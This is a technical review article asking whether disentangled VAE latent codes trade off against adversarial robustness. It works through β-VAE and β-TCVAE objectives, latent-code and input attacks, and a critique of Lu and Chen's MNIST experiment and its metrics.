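# Adversarial robustness and disentanglement of latent representations: is there a trade-off?

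## What are disentangled latent codes, and how can they be attacked?

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together to compress data and rebuild it. The encoder turns an input, such as an image, into a short list of numbers called the latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. People who build these models often hope for a disentangled code, in which each number governs one recognisable property of the image, such as the lighting or the angle of an object. Security researchers worry that a small, well-chosen change to the input or the code can make the decoder produce a badly wrong image.

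In *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) found that training for disentanglement made models harder to attack through the input image. Lu and Chen (2023) later reported, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, that stronger training of this kind made a decoder easier to attack through the latent code.

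Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, trained models on images of a single soft-edged blob on a black canvas. The images differ only in the blob's position, so two numbers (horizontal and vertical position) are enough to rebuild any of them. Their standard model spread the position over four coordinates of the code, while a second model, trained with strong pressure towards disentanglement, used two. When they gradually changed one coordinate of the second model's code, the blob moved smoothly. The standard model mostly behaved the same way, but at certain places in its code space a tiny change made the blob jump or produced two blobs.

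Those jumps are weak points even without an attacker. The stronger pressure removed them here, which fits poorly with Lu and Chen's result. But this is a toy dataset with two factors, and no one searched for the worst case.

### How a variational autoencoder learns its code

Nearly all the work on this question uses the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. An ordinary encoder outputs one code per input. A VAE's encoder outputs a distribution over codes, the posterior q(z|x), where x is the input and z the code. In the usual version this is a Gaussian with a mean μⱼ(x) and a standard deviation σⱼ(x) for each coordinate j, and with no correlation between coordinates. During training the model draws a code at random from that distribution,

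z = μ(x) + σ(x) ⊙ η,

where η is standard normal noise and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The decoder then has to rebuild x from this noisy code. Training maximises, on average over the dataset,

L(x) = E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ).

The first term rewards reconstruction. It is the expected log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, averaged over codes drawn from the posterior. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the posterior and a fixed prior p(z), typically a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The whole expression is commonly called the evidence lower bound because it is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to x.

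For Gaussians the penalty has a closed form:

KL = ½ Σⱼ ( μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ² ).

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input incurs no penalty but gives the decoder no information. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 specifies its value quite precisely and incurs a penalty of about 3.8 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Burgess and colleagues therefore treat each coordinate as a noisy channel. To send more information through it, the encoder must spread the means further apart or shrink the noise, and both increase the penalty.

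A heavy penalty encourages smoothness by making the posteriors of different images overlap, so that a code drawn for one image could easily have come from another. These confusions hurt reconstruction least when the two images look alike, so training pushes similar images towards neighbouring codes. Willetts and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, where the encoder and decoder have almost no noise. Neighbouring codes then need not decode to similar images, and the encoder and decoder can work like a lookup table.

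### One coordinate per factor

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, define a disentangled representation as one in which single coordinates respond to changes in single factors of variation and are relatively unaffected by changes in the others. Most later authors share this definition. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, give the example of an axis that encodes hair colour in pictures of people. Moving along that axis changes the hair but not the face.

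On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, Higgins and colleagues obtained separate coordinates for head direction, emotion and hair style. In their standard VAE, the coordinate that turned the head also changed the person's emotion, gender and glasses.

A person can read a disentangled code and edit an image by changing one number without disturbing the rest. Higgins and colleagues also hoped that such codes would help models generalise better. A model that stores colour and size separately might handle a big green apple after seeing only small green ones and big red ones.

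It is less clear how well the idea applies to real photographs. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, concede that the one-coordinate-one-factor definition does not allow for correlated factors or hierarchies among them, and that it suits synthetic data better than most realistic datasets. In portraits, for instance, grey hair is correlated with age. There are also several ways to score disentanglement, and their results do not always agree.

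### What β multiplies

The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues changes one thing in the VAE objective, a weight β on the penalty:

L(x) = E[ log p(x|z) ] − β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ).

Setting β = 1 recovers the ordinary VAE. Larger values push the code more strongly towards a prior with independent coordinates, which Higgins and colleagues hypothesised would favour one factor per coordinate. The right value depends on the data and the architecture. They used β = 5 for images of chairs, 20 for synthetic faces and 250 for CelebA, so the same β may constrain the code by quite different amounts in different experiments.

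Limiting the information in a latent code removes detail, and Burgess and colleagues showed in what order the detail is lost. They gave a simplified model the true factors of small white shapes on a black background and let it pass on only a limited amount of information about them. At 3.1 nats, the output showed only where the shape was. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and its rotation by 23.8. A heavily penalised code may therefore have dropped some factors altogether, which matters when comparing the robustness of models with different β.

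To see what β does in more detail, one needs the aggregate posterior, the distribution of codes over the entire dataset of N examples:

q(z) = (1/N) Σₙ q(z|xₙ).

A single image's posterior has uncorrelated coordinates by construction, but the aggregate need not. If every image with a high first coordinate also has a high second one, the coordinates of q(z) depend on each other. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the average KL penalty into three parts:

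average KL = I(z; n) + KL( q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ) ) + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) ).

The first part is the mutual information between the code and the example's index n, which measures how much the code reveals about which example it came from. The second is the total correlation (TC), which compares the joint distribution of the coordinates with the product of their separate distributions. It is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent. The third, the dimension-wise KL, measures how much each coordinate's separate distribution differs from the prior.

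A β-VAE multiplies all three by β. Chen and colleagues proposed the β-TCVAE, which multiplies only the total correlation.

| Model | Weight on mutual information | Weight on total correlation | Weight on dimension-wise KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β-VAE | β | β | β |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 |

Kim and Mnih independently arrived at an equivalent objective, FactorVAE. It keeps the ordinary VAE penalty and adds γ times the total correlation, so it corresponds to β = 1 + γ in the table. Both groups had to estimate the total correlation, because q(z) depends on the whole dataset. Chen and colleagues used a weighted, biased estimate from each training batch. Kim and Mnih trained a second network to distinguish real codes from codes whose coordinates had been shuffled between examples.

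The mutual information is spared because penalising it removes information the decoder needs. Kim and Mnih blame this penalty for the poor reconstructions of β-VAEs, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments the β-TCVAE reached higher disentanglement scores while remaining a better model of the data. When Chen and colleagues set the weight on mutual information to zero, performance hardly changed, which suggests that most of the disentanglement came from penalising the total correlation. However, *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still treats the role of mutual information in disentangling as controversial. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) bases its objective on a similar division between how much information passes through the code and how the coordinates share it.

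Low total correlation does not guarantee a disentangled code. Kim and Mnih point to the degenerate case in which the posterior equals the prior for every input, so the total correlation is zero but the code is empty. Rotation gives a second case. Suppose the blobs' positions followed a round Gaussian distribution. A code that stores horizontal and vertical position in separate coordinates has independent coordinates, but so does a code that stores their sum and difference. Only the first is disentangled. Higgins and colleagues make the same point about principal component analysis, which yields uncorrelated coordinates with no particular tendency to line up with meaningful factors. So β sets the amount of pressure in training, but one still has to check whether the resulting code is disentangled.

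### Attacking the code and attacking the input

Take a trained model with decoder dec and encoder mean μ. A latent-code attack leaves the input alone and changes the code. In its untargeted form, where any damage will do, Lu and Chen's attacker looks for

the code z′ that maximises D( dec(z′), dec(z) ), subject to ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ε.

Here D is some measure of difference between images (they mostly used mean squared error) and ε is the attack budget. The attack doesn't use the encoder once z exists, and z can even be a random draw from the prior.

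An input attack changes the image and lets the encoder carry the change forward. The untargeted version looks for

the input x′ that maximises D( dec(μ(x′)), dec(μ(x)) ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Some attackers measure the damage in the latent code, as the distance between μ(x′) and μ(x). Others measure it at the output, which Camuto and colleagues call a maximum damage attack. Wherever they measure it, the ε of an input attack is an amount of pixel change, while the ε of a latent-code attack is a distance in code space, so equal values of ε don't imply equally strong attacks.

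Willetts and colleagues name two conditions that make a VAE vulnerable. Small changes in the input can cause large changes in the encoding, and small changes in the code can cause large changes in the reconstruction. An input attack can exploit both. A latent-code attack can exploit only the second, because it acts only on the decoder, but the attacker can make a damaging change to the code directly, without having to find an image that produces it.

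A targeted attack aims at a particular wrong output. For the latent-code version, the attacker minimises D( dec(z′), xₜ ) within the same budget, where xₜ is the target image. Lu and Chen used an all-black picture as their target. Targeted input attacks usually go by way of the code. The attacker looks for a distortion d that minimises

KL( q(z|x + d) ‖ q(z|xₜ) ) + λ‖d‖,

so that the encoder gives the distorted image nearly the same posterior as the target. The decoder then rebuilds the target without further help. This formula has no fixed budget. The weight λ makes large distortions expensive instead, and an attacker tries many values of it. In one example Willetts and colleagues distorted a photograph of Hugh Jackman until a standard VAE rebuilt a face much like Anna Wintour's.

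*Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (2016) is an early source for this method. It matched codes by Euclidean distance in ordinary autoencoders and by KL divergence in VAEs, where KL divergence worked better than Euclidean distance. The attacks succeeded, although *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes them as much harder than attacks on classifiers.

### Projected gradient descent

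Attackers can't feasibly find the exact worst change when the model is a neural network, so they search for a damaging one. Lu and Chen used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard search procedure that works on both codes and inputs.

1. Start at z, or at a random point close to it.
2. Decode the current code and compute the gradient of the attack objective, which shows how each coordinate affects the damage.
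3. Take a step of size α in the direction that makes the damage worse. Many versions keep only the sign of the gradient, so that every coordinate moves by the same amount.
4. If the code has left the permitted region around z, move it back to the nearest permitted point. This is the projection.
5. Repeat a fixed number of times.

An untargeted attack with squared error needs a random start. The error and its gradient are both zero at z, so a search that started there would never move.

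The maximum size of an attack depends on the shape of the permitted region as well as on ε. A Euclidean budget allows changes within a ball of radius ε, and projection shortens any longer displacement to length ε. Clipping each coordinate to within ε of its original value instead allows changes within a cube, whose corners are about 3.2ε from the centre for a code of 10 coordinates and about 11.3ε for one of 128. Lu and Chen define their budget as a Euclidean distance, but their update rule takes sign steps and then clips, and they do not explain what the clipping does. They used ten steps with α = 1, in codes of 10, 30 and 128 coordinates depending on the dataset. The ambiguity should have little effect on comparisons between models with the same code length, but it makes it hard to know how large an attack with "ε = 1" was, or to compare results across datasets.

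PGD gives only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, so even if it does little damage, a stronger attack might do more.

### A confusing name

Much of the literature calls the targeted input attack a "latent space attack". Willetts and colleagues use the term, and so does *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021), which describes the attack as the best-performing one on VAEs at the time. Both works add the perturbation to the input x. The name refers to the latent code because that is where the attacker measures success. A reader who takes the name literally will conclude that the 2019 and 2023 studies ran the same attack and got opposite answers.

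The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) follows the same usage. Its "latent attack" searches for an input whose code matches a target code.

Attacks on the code itself are rarer. *LatentPoison* (2017) altered a VAE's codes directly, adding a vector that moved samples from one class to the other. Lu and Chen later presented their work as the first study of robustness in the latent space of generative autoencoders, despite this earlier attack. They do seem to have added the comparison across levels of β.

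### When can an attacker reach the code?

In many applications, outsiders cannot change the latent code directly. If the encoder and decoder run inside one program, an outsider controls at most the input, and a latent-code attack is better read as a test of how smooth the decoder is.

An attacker can target the code directly when the encoder and decoder are separated. *Adversarial examples for generative models* (2017) considers a VAE as a compression scheme, in which a sender encodes an image and transmits only the code, and a receiver decodes it. Its attacks still alter the sender's image. Lu and Chen instead put the attacker on the channel, where noise or deliberate interference can alter the code in transit. They mention compressed sensing, a family of methods for rebuilding a signal from a few measurements, as another setting where the two halves are separate.

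Their argument assumes that the attacker can access the codes and can see what the decoder outputs for any code. Both assumptions would plausibly hold in two settings they do not discuss. One is an archive that stores images as codes and decodes them on request, where anyone with write access could alter an entry. The other is an editing tool or programming interface that accepts codes directly from users.

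Lu and Chen say that the attacker need not know the decoder's internals. PGD needs gradients, though, which are easiest to compute with the decoder's weights. An attacker without the weights could estimate the gradient by changing each coordinate slightly in turn and observing the output. For a code of 10 coordinates, this takes about eleven queries per step, compared with thousands for an input attack on even a small image, so short codes are comparatively easy to attack without the weights.

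An attacker with full control of the channel could replace the entire code with that of another picture, and no amount of robustness in the decoder would help. The budget ε, which keeps changes small, makes sense where something limits the attacker, such as a cap on the power of an interfering signal or a check by the receiver that rejects unusual codes. *LatentPoison* raises the second possibility, noting that inspecting the codes might reveal tampering but that smaller changes are harder to detect.

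## Which experiment suggested a trade-off, and how strong is it?

One experiment in Lu and Chen's July 2023 preprint concerns disentanglement. They trained β-TCVAEs, which put the weight β on the total correlation alone, at β = 1, 5, 10, 30 and 50. For training data they used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They then ran a latent-code attack on each model and compared how much it degraded the decoded digits.

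They knew of the earlier finding about input attacks and took it as common knowledge that stronger disentangling makes reconstructions less accurate. They asked whether it also reduces latent robustness, and concluded that disentangling strength "does damage the latent adversarial robustness".

Their MNIST models store each digit as ten numbers. The encoder has four convolutional layers and the decoder reverses them. They list no separate settings for the β experiment, so it presumably used these settings and their usual attack of ten PGD steps.

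The attack's target was an all-black image. MNIST digits are pale strokes on a black background, so the attacker only has to erase the strokes. With an ordinary VAE, Lu and Chen got nearly all-black output at ε = 1, but a receiver would immediately notice that the digit was missing. The experiment doesn't show whether stronger disentangling makes it easier to turn a 3 into an 8, and Lu and Chen report no untargeted attack at different values of β.

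### Scoring the damage

Lu and Chen scored the attacked images in four ways.

- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures pixel error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels: PSNR = 10 log₁₀( MAX² / MSE ), where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE the mean squared error. Higher is better.
- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small patches of two images by brightness, contrast and pattern. For patches with means m₁ and m₂, variances s₁² and s₂² and covariance s₁₂, it equals (2m₁m₂ + c₁)(2s₁₂ + c₂) / ( (m₁² + m₂² + c₁)(s₁² + s₂² + c₂) ), where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1.
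- Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) feeds both images through a network trained to classify photographs and measures how far apart the network's internal activations are. Identical images score 0, so lower is better.
- Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images. It summarises the network features of each set by a mean m and a covariance matrix C, and computes ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr( C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½ ). Lower is better.

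They rely mainly on SSIM and LPIPS, which they consider closer to what people see than raw pixel error. FID is the least suitable of the four metrics here. It needs many images to estimate the covariances well, and they mention attack batches of 8 but not the total number of images. Their FID values are also below 0.001, while published values usually range from about one to several hundred, so they must have used an unusual version of the score, which they don't describe.

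For each model and score, they plotted the score against the attack budget ε. To reduce a curve to one number they adapted an area measure from *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*. They drew a horizontal limit line L on the bad side of the curves and computed the area between the line and each curve:

area = ∫ ( L − score(ε) ) dε, when low scores are good (LPIPS, FID),

area = ∫ ( score(ε) − L ) dε, when high scores are good (SSIM, PSNR).

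They explain this for LPIPS and SSIM, and the same reasoning applies to FID and PSNR. A larger area means that image quality stayed further from the limit, so the model was more robust. For the β experiment, they set the limits at 0.06 for LPIPS, 0.75 for SSIM, 0.0003 for FID and 34 decibels for PSNR.

### The results

The table gives the areas that Lu and Chen report, with the change from β = 1 in brackets.

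| β | LPIPS area | SSIM area | PSNR area | FID area (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02086 | 0.08434 | 0.972 | 1.283 |
| 5 | 0.02082 (−0.2%) | 0.08479 (+0.5%) | 1.009 (+3.8%) | 1.119 (−12.8%) |
| 10 | 0.02033 (−2.5%) | 0.08334 (−1.2%) | 0.944 (−2.8%) | 1.038 (−19.1%) |
| 30 | 0.01958 (−6.2%) | 0.08127 (−3.6%) | 0.883 (−9.1%) | 1.171 (−8.7%) |
| 50 | 0.01786 (−14.4%) | 0.07435 (−11.8%) | 0.789 (−18.8%) | 1.229 (−4.2%) |

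All four areas are smaller at β = 50 than at β = 1, but they change very little at first. SSIM and PSNR even improve slightly at β = 5. Between 80% and 90% of the total fall in LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR comes after β = 10, and more than half comes between β = 30 and β = 50. Someone who stopped at β = 10 would probably have reported no effect on those three scores.

FID is worst at β = 10 and then improves over the range where the other scores get worse. Lu and Chen acknowledge that FID and PSNR are not monotonic but say both "show a similar trend", which is fair for PSNR but hard to defend for FID.

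The strongest evidence for a trade-off is that LPIPS worsens with each increase in β. If β had no effect, the five models would fall into exactly that order by chance only once in 120 tries. SSIM and PSNR add less evidence than they seem to, because all the scores come from the same five models and the same kind of attack. Some trend at high β is still likely, but its size and cause are less clear.

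### How large is a fall of 14%?

The percentages depend heavily on where the limit lines sit. Suppose the attacks ran from ε = 0 to ε = 1, as in Lu and Chen's other MNIST experiments. The area is then simply the average distance between the curve and the line, which makes it possible to recover the average scores:

| Score, averaged over attack sizes | β = 1 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.039 | 0.042 |
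| SSIM | 0.834 | 0.824 |
| PSNR (decibels) | 34.97 | 34.79 |

On this reading, SSIM drops by 0.01 and PSNR by less than 0.2 dB. The changes look large as percentages because the lines lie close to the curves. In the other experiments with the all-black target, the lines are at 0.15 for LPIPS and 0.4 for SSIM. With those lines, the same curves would give falls of about 2.7% and 2.3% instead of 14% and 12%.

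If the attacks covered a shorter range, the average differences were larger. But LPIPS can't go below zero, so an area of 0.0209 under a line at 0.06 requires a range of at least 0.35. Even at that range, the average drop would be about 0.03 in SSIM and about half a decibel in PSNR.

The limit lines also suggest that the attacks were mild. Each line has to lie on the worse side of the curves, so SSIM must have stayed above 0.75 and PSNR above 34 decibels at every attack size. On an ordinary pixel scale, 34 decibels means a typical error of about 2% of the black-to-white range, while replacing an average MNIST digit with solid black gives roughly 10 decibels. Either the attacks fell far short of their all-black target, or Lu and Chen computed PSNR on some other scale.

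As far as they report, they trained one model per value of β, and they give no error bars. This matters because a network trained twice from different random starting weights can end up with noticeably different robustness. *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, from which they took the idea of the area, describes its experiments on three datasets as statistically validated.

Lu and Chen's figures give some idea of how much their areas can vary. A β-TCVAE with β = 1 has the same objective as an ordinary VAE, which they also attacked on MNIST with the same target elsewhere in the study. If both experiments covered attack sizes from 0 to 1, the average SSIM was 0.778 for the ordinary VAE and 0.834 for the β-TCVAE with β = 1. That gap is more than five times the gap between β = 1 and β = 50.

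They also tested two VAEs with other penalties, MMD-VAE and SWT-VAE, in two separate experiments with the same dataset, target and limit lines. The SSIM areas were 0.305 and 0.514 in one experiment and 0.183 for both in the other. Differences this large probably come from an unreported setting that changed between experiments, such as the range of ε or the weight on the penalty. The five β-TCVAEs may well have shared all settings except β, which would make the comparison among them cleaner. But an unreported setting can evidently change these areas much more than β did.

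They also ran the β experiment on MNIST alone. In their comparison of VAEs with different penalties, the curves were clearly separate on MNIST, close together on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and overlapping on CelebA, so the effect of β might also shrink on harder data.

### Were the images worse before the attack?

A model with a high β can score badly under attack because it reconstructs badly even without an attack. If its curve starts lower at ε = 0 and falls at the same rate as the others, the area under it is smaller even though the attack did no extra damage. On the estimates above, a drop of 0.01 in SSIM, or 0.18 decibels in PSNR, on clean inputs would account for the entire difference between β = 1 and β = 50. A drop of that size would be unsurprising, since Lu and Chen expect reconstructions to get worse as β rises.

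Whether this happened depends on what they compared the attacked images with. If they used the original input image, poor clean reconstructions lower the whole curve. If they used the model's own clean reconstruction, every model starts with a perfect score at ε = 0 and this particular problem disappears. Their wording fits either. The PSNR areas suggest they used the input image, because two identical images have zero error and an infinite PSNR, which would make the area infinite unless they left out or capped the first point.

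However, Lu and Chen describe the LPIPS scores as growing faster at larger β. A steeper curve would mean that the attack really did more damage, but they tabulate only the area under the curve, which depends on both its starting height and its slope. Subtracting each model's score at ε = 0 before integrating would have separated the two.

Poor reconstruction can also hide damage. A decoder that returns much the same blurry digit for every code would be very hard to attack, so a high-β model that had lost much of its detail could look more robust than it is. Correcting for reconstruction quality therefore might not weaken the result.

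### Was the attack equally strong against every model?

Lu and Chen's attack takes sign steps of size 1 and then clips the result, which makes for a crude search when the budget ε is no larger than 1. Suppose the clipping acts on each coordinate separately. The first step moves every coordinate by 1, and clipping pulls it back to +ε or −ε. If the gradient for a coordinate later changes sign, the next step moves it from +ε to ε − 1, and clipping then puts it at −ε for any ε up to 0.5. Up to that budget, the attack reaches only corners of the permitted cube. Ten steps can reach at most ten of the 1,024 corners for a ten-number code, and the attack never tests a point inside the cube or a change to just one coordinate.

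If the clipping instead shortens the whole displacement to length ε, the steps are no finer. Each one still moves all ten coordinates by similar amounts. (The choice between the two also affects how much an attacker gains from coordinates that the decoder ignores.)

A coarse search finds less damage than a careful one, and the gap may differ between models. Large steps work well against a decoder whose output changes steadily in one direction, but they might jump over another decoder's narrow weak spots and make it look safe. So the β = 50 model may be more fragile, or its weak points may just be easier to find. Rerunning the attack with more, smaller steps and several random starts would help to distinguish these two explanations.

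A second problem is that the budget isn't scaled to how widely a model spreads its codes. If we divide all of a trained autoencoder's codes by four and have the decoder first multiply them by four, the reconstructions and the disentanglement stay the same. But a change of size 0.25 in the new code has the same effect as a change of size 1 in the old one, so the model looks four times as fragile.

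The prior discourages such shrinking because it favours coordinates with a variance of 1, but it doesn't fix the spread exactly. In a β-TCVAE, the penalty that ties each coordinate to the prior keeps a weight of 1 while β rises from 1 to 50. This changes the balance between the terms a great deal, so the codes might spread out or contract. Lu and Chen plot the average size of the code values for an ordinary VAE but don't report it for different values of β.

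*RAC* (2026), which describes an autoencoder that decodes in several steps, shows a simple way around this. Its robustness test adds random noise to the code in proportion to the codes' standard deviation, so a given noise level causes the same relative disturbance in each model. The test compares the models image by image on 1,000 photographs and reports 95% confidence intervals. It involves no attacker, but the same scaling would work for an attack budget.

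### β is a setting, and disentanglement is an outcome

Lu and Chen draw a conclusion about disentanglement without measuring it. They assumed that a larger β produced a more disentangled code. They also do not report the total correlation of the codes, which would at least have shown whether the penalty had its intended effect.

The assumption is doubtful at high β. Vu, Wan and Wei (2026), in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, trained β-VAEs at eight values of β from 1 to 256, with ten random seeds, on three image datasets whose true factors are known. They measured disentanglement with two scores. The mutual information gap (MIG) measures how much more information about a factor the most informative coordinate carries than the second most informative one. The gap is large when only one coordinate encodes the factor. Separated attribute predictability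 (SAP) is a similar comparison, based on how well each coordinate predicts the factor.

On all three datasets, both scores peaked at an intermediate β and got worse at high β. Vu and colleagues attribute the drop to lost information. A strong penalty leaves so little information in the code that no coordinate is much more informative about a factor than the others. They prove that in a simplified linear model, training with any β above 1 drives the information about the factors to zero, though the decline is more gradual in real networks.

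These were β-VAEs. A β-TCVAE puts no extra weight on the mutual information, so its disentanglement scores might peak at a higher β or fall less sharply. But if disentanglement in Lu and Chen's models also peaked near β = 10, then most of the loss of robustness occurred while disentanglement was falling too. The experiment would then support the opposite of their conclusion, or at least provide no evidence about disentanglement.

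MNIST is a poor dataset for testing this trade-off. Its labels identify the digit but not the slant or thickness of the strokes, so there are no known factors for computing MIG or SAP. Repeating the attack on a dataset with known factors, such as one of those Vu and colleagues used, would let researchers plot latent robustness directly against measured disentanglement.

Disentangling could still conceivably make a model less robust. The class-changing attack in *LatentPoison* succeeded mainly because the latent space had a nearly linear structure. If disentangling made that structure more regular, it could also make damaging directions easier to find, but neither study tested this.

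### What has happened since

The study appeared in *Neural Computing and Applications* in March 2024. Lu and Chen kept the preprint's abstract almost unchanged, including its mention of a "potential trade-off" between robustness and disentanglement. That wording is more cautious than the preprint's conclusion about the β experiment, and probably closer to what the data support.

No work from 2024 to 2026 is known to replicate or contradict the β experiment, though some may exist. The closest later work changes either the kind of disturbance or the range of β.

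*Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) compares a β-VAE with two models, IDVAE and Aux-VAE, that receive extra information about the true factors during training. The β-VAE was poorly disentangled and degraded more under attack than the other two, which were partly disentangled. This comparison has the advantage of measuring disentanglement as well as robustness, but the attack changed the input image, so the result provides little evidence about attacks on the latent code.

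Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models*, studied disturbances to the code in the autoencoders of latent diffusion models, which generate images by producing a latent code and then decoding it. These autoencoders are usually β-VAEs with a tiny β, around one millionth, because their designers want accurate reconstructions. The diffusion model produces codes with small errors, which the decoder has to tolerate.

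Li and colleagues found that it often copes badly. For a small amount of posterior noise σ, taken as equal in every coordinate, the expected squared error is approximately

‖x − dec(μ)‖² + σ² · T(μ),

where T(μ) is the sum of the squared gains of the decoder at μ, that is, its overall sensitivity to small changes in the code. Training can reduce the second term by shrinking σ, and with almost no penalty there is little to stop it. The noise then nearly vanishes, so the decoder gets no practice with codes that are slightly wrong. In a two-dimensional toy example, the codes collapsed into a thin needle, and small random disturbances pushed them into regions where the decoder produced rubbish.

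Too little regularisation, then, makes the decoder fragile. Li and colleagues mention that the designers of GIVT, another image generator, dealt with the same problem by strengthening the KL penalty, the opposite of what one would do on a simple reading of Lu and Chen. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because Li and colleagues' concerns random errors and weights far below 1 on the whole KL penalty, while Lu and Chen's concerns deliberate attacks and weights from 1 to 50 on the total correlation. Latent robustness could improve as regularisation rises from almost nothing, then decline when it becomes very strong.

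## What happens when the input is attacked instead?

Most of the evidence on β and robustness comes from input attacks, and it is mostly at odds with Lu and Chen's result. In three studies, models with a moderately high β were harder to attack through the image than models with a low β. Two of the studies also found signs that the benefit shrinks or disappears when β is too high.

### Targeted attacks on β-TCVAEs

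Willetts and colleagues trained β-TCVAEs, the kind of model that Lu and Chen later used, on three sets of synthetic images: dSprites (simple white shapes), Chairs (computer-rendered chairs) and 3D Faces. They then ran the targeted input attack, in which the weight λ controls how heavily a large distortion d is penalized.

Willetts and colleagues searched more thoroughly than Lu and Chen, who took ten coarse steps. They used L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, and tried 50 values of λ on each of 20 images, for a total of 1,000 attacks per code length. They tested six code lengths between 4 and 128 and found that length had little effect on how well the attacks worked.

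Willetts and colleagues measured robustness by the attacker's final loss. A low loss means a small distortion was enough to match the target's posterior closely. On all three datasets, the loss was much higher for β above 1 than at β = 1, where the model is an ordinary VAE. It generally rose with β, but in many cases it fell when β became too large. They link this fall to the weaker pressure to reconstruct the image.

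The fall is hard to interpret. If the penalty is so heavy that the encoder outputs the same posterior for every image, the attacker matches the target's posterior without changing any pixels, and the loss drops to zero. But the decoder produces the same picture as before, so the attacker has achieved nothing. A low loss at high β may simply mean that the code has lost information. A β-TCVAE should resist this collapse because it puts no extra weight on the mutual information. Willetts and colleagues warn that with small training batches it behaves much like a β-VAE in practice, but they trained on batches of 1,024 images, which should limit the problem.

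The rise is also imperfect evidence. The largest λ was 2²⁰, about a million, where the penalty for almost any distortion outweighs the gain. The attacker then leaves the image unchanged, and the loss is just the KL divergence between the posteriors of two different images. Half of the 50 values of λ are above 1, so the averages partly reflect how far apart the posteriors of different images are before any attack. That distance could change with β even if attacks got no harder. Dividing each loss by its value at d = 0 would have helped.

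KL divergence avoids the scaling problem in Lu and Chen's experiment because the divergence between any two posteriors stays the same if a model's code means and noise both shrink fourfold.

Willetts and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other attacks. One replaced the KL divergence with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which for these Gaussians depends only on the differences in mean and standard deviation. The other targeted the output, using an objective that makes the target image as probable as possible under the attacked model. Models with β above 1 did better than the ordinary VAE under all three attacks.

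### Is it only blur?

Blur can make a model look robust to input attacks too. Willetts and colleagues checked for this by following two distances as β rose. The first was the distance between the target image and the model's own reconstruction of it, which measures blur. The second was the distance between the target and the output under attack. (A figure caption gives the second as the distance to the attacked input, but the main text describes it as the output, which makes more sense.)

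For attacks on the posterior, the second distance grew faster than the first, so blur alone doesn't explain why the attacks failed. The difference was much less clear for attacks on the output, so blur could still account for a good part of the apparent robustness to them.

A test with random noise agrees with the main result. Willetts and colleagues added Gaussian noise at three strengths to the Chairs images and measured how much probability the decoder assigned to the original image. Models with β between 2 and 10 did far better than those with β = 1. This shows that the higher-β models are robust to ordinary disturbances, although an attacker's distortion is very different from random noise.

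### What a classifier makes of the attacked code

The most concrete evidence comes from classifiers that take a VAE's code or reconstruction as input. Willetts and colleagues trained such classifiers on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). The attacker picked a target image with a different label and attacked the VAE with λ = 1. Each dataset has ten classes, so random guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.10.

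| Dataset | What the classifier reads | VAE: clean → attacked | β-TCVAE: clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Code | 0.72 → 0.15 | 0.69 → 0.46 |
| SVHN | Reconstruction | 0.67 → 0.13 | 0.64 → 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | Code | 0.57 → 0.16 | 0.49 → 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Reconstruction | 0.44 → 0.07 | 0.42 → 0.32 |

The attacked accuracies are as published, and the clean accuracies are calculated by adding the published drops to them. The reconstruction rows show results for a convolutional classifier. A simpler classifier applied to the reconstructions gave smaller differences in the same direction.

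The rows for the code are especially useful because the classifier doesn't use the decoder's output, so blur can't protect it. On SVHN, the β-TCVAE's code kept about two thirds of its clean accuracy under attack, while the VAE's kept about a fifth. The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10, where the β-TCVAE's clean accuracy was also eight points lower than the VAE's. These models are more robust than a plain VAE, but an accuracy of 0.26 is still too low to rely on in practice.

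The added robustness comes with worse reconstructions. On Chairs and 3D Faces, the evidence lower bound fell as β rose, even when Willetts and colleagues computed it without the extra weight used in training. On CelebA with β = 20, the β-TCVAE lost many of the finer features that distinguish one face from another. When they attacked the photograph of Hugh Jackman to make the output look like Anna Wintour, the β-TCVAE's output resembled neither. An attack can therefore miss its target and still ruin the image, but the defence is scored as successful if it is judged by the attack loss.

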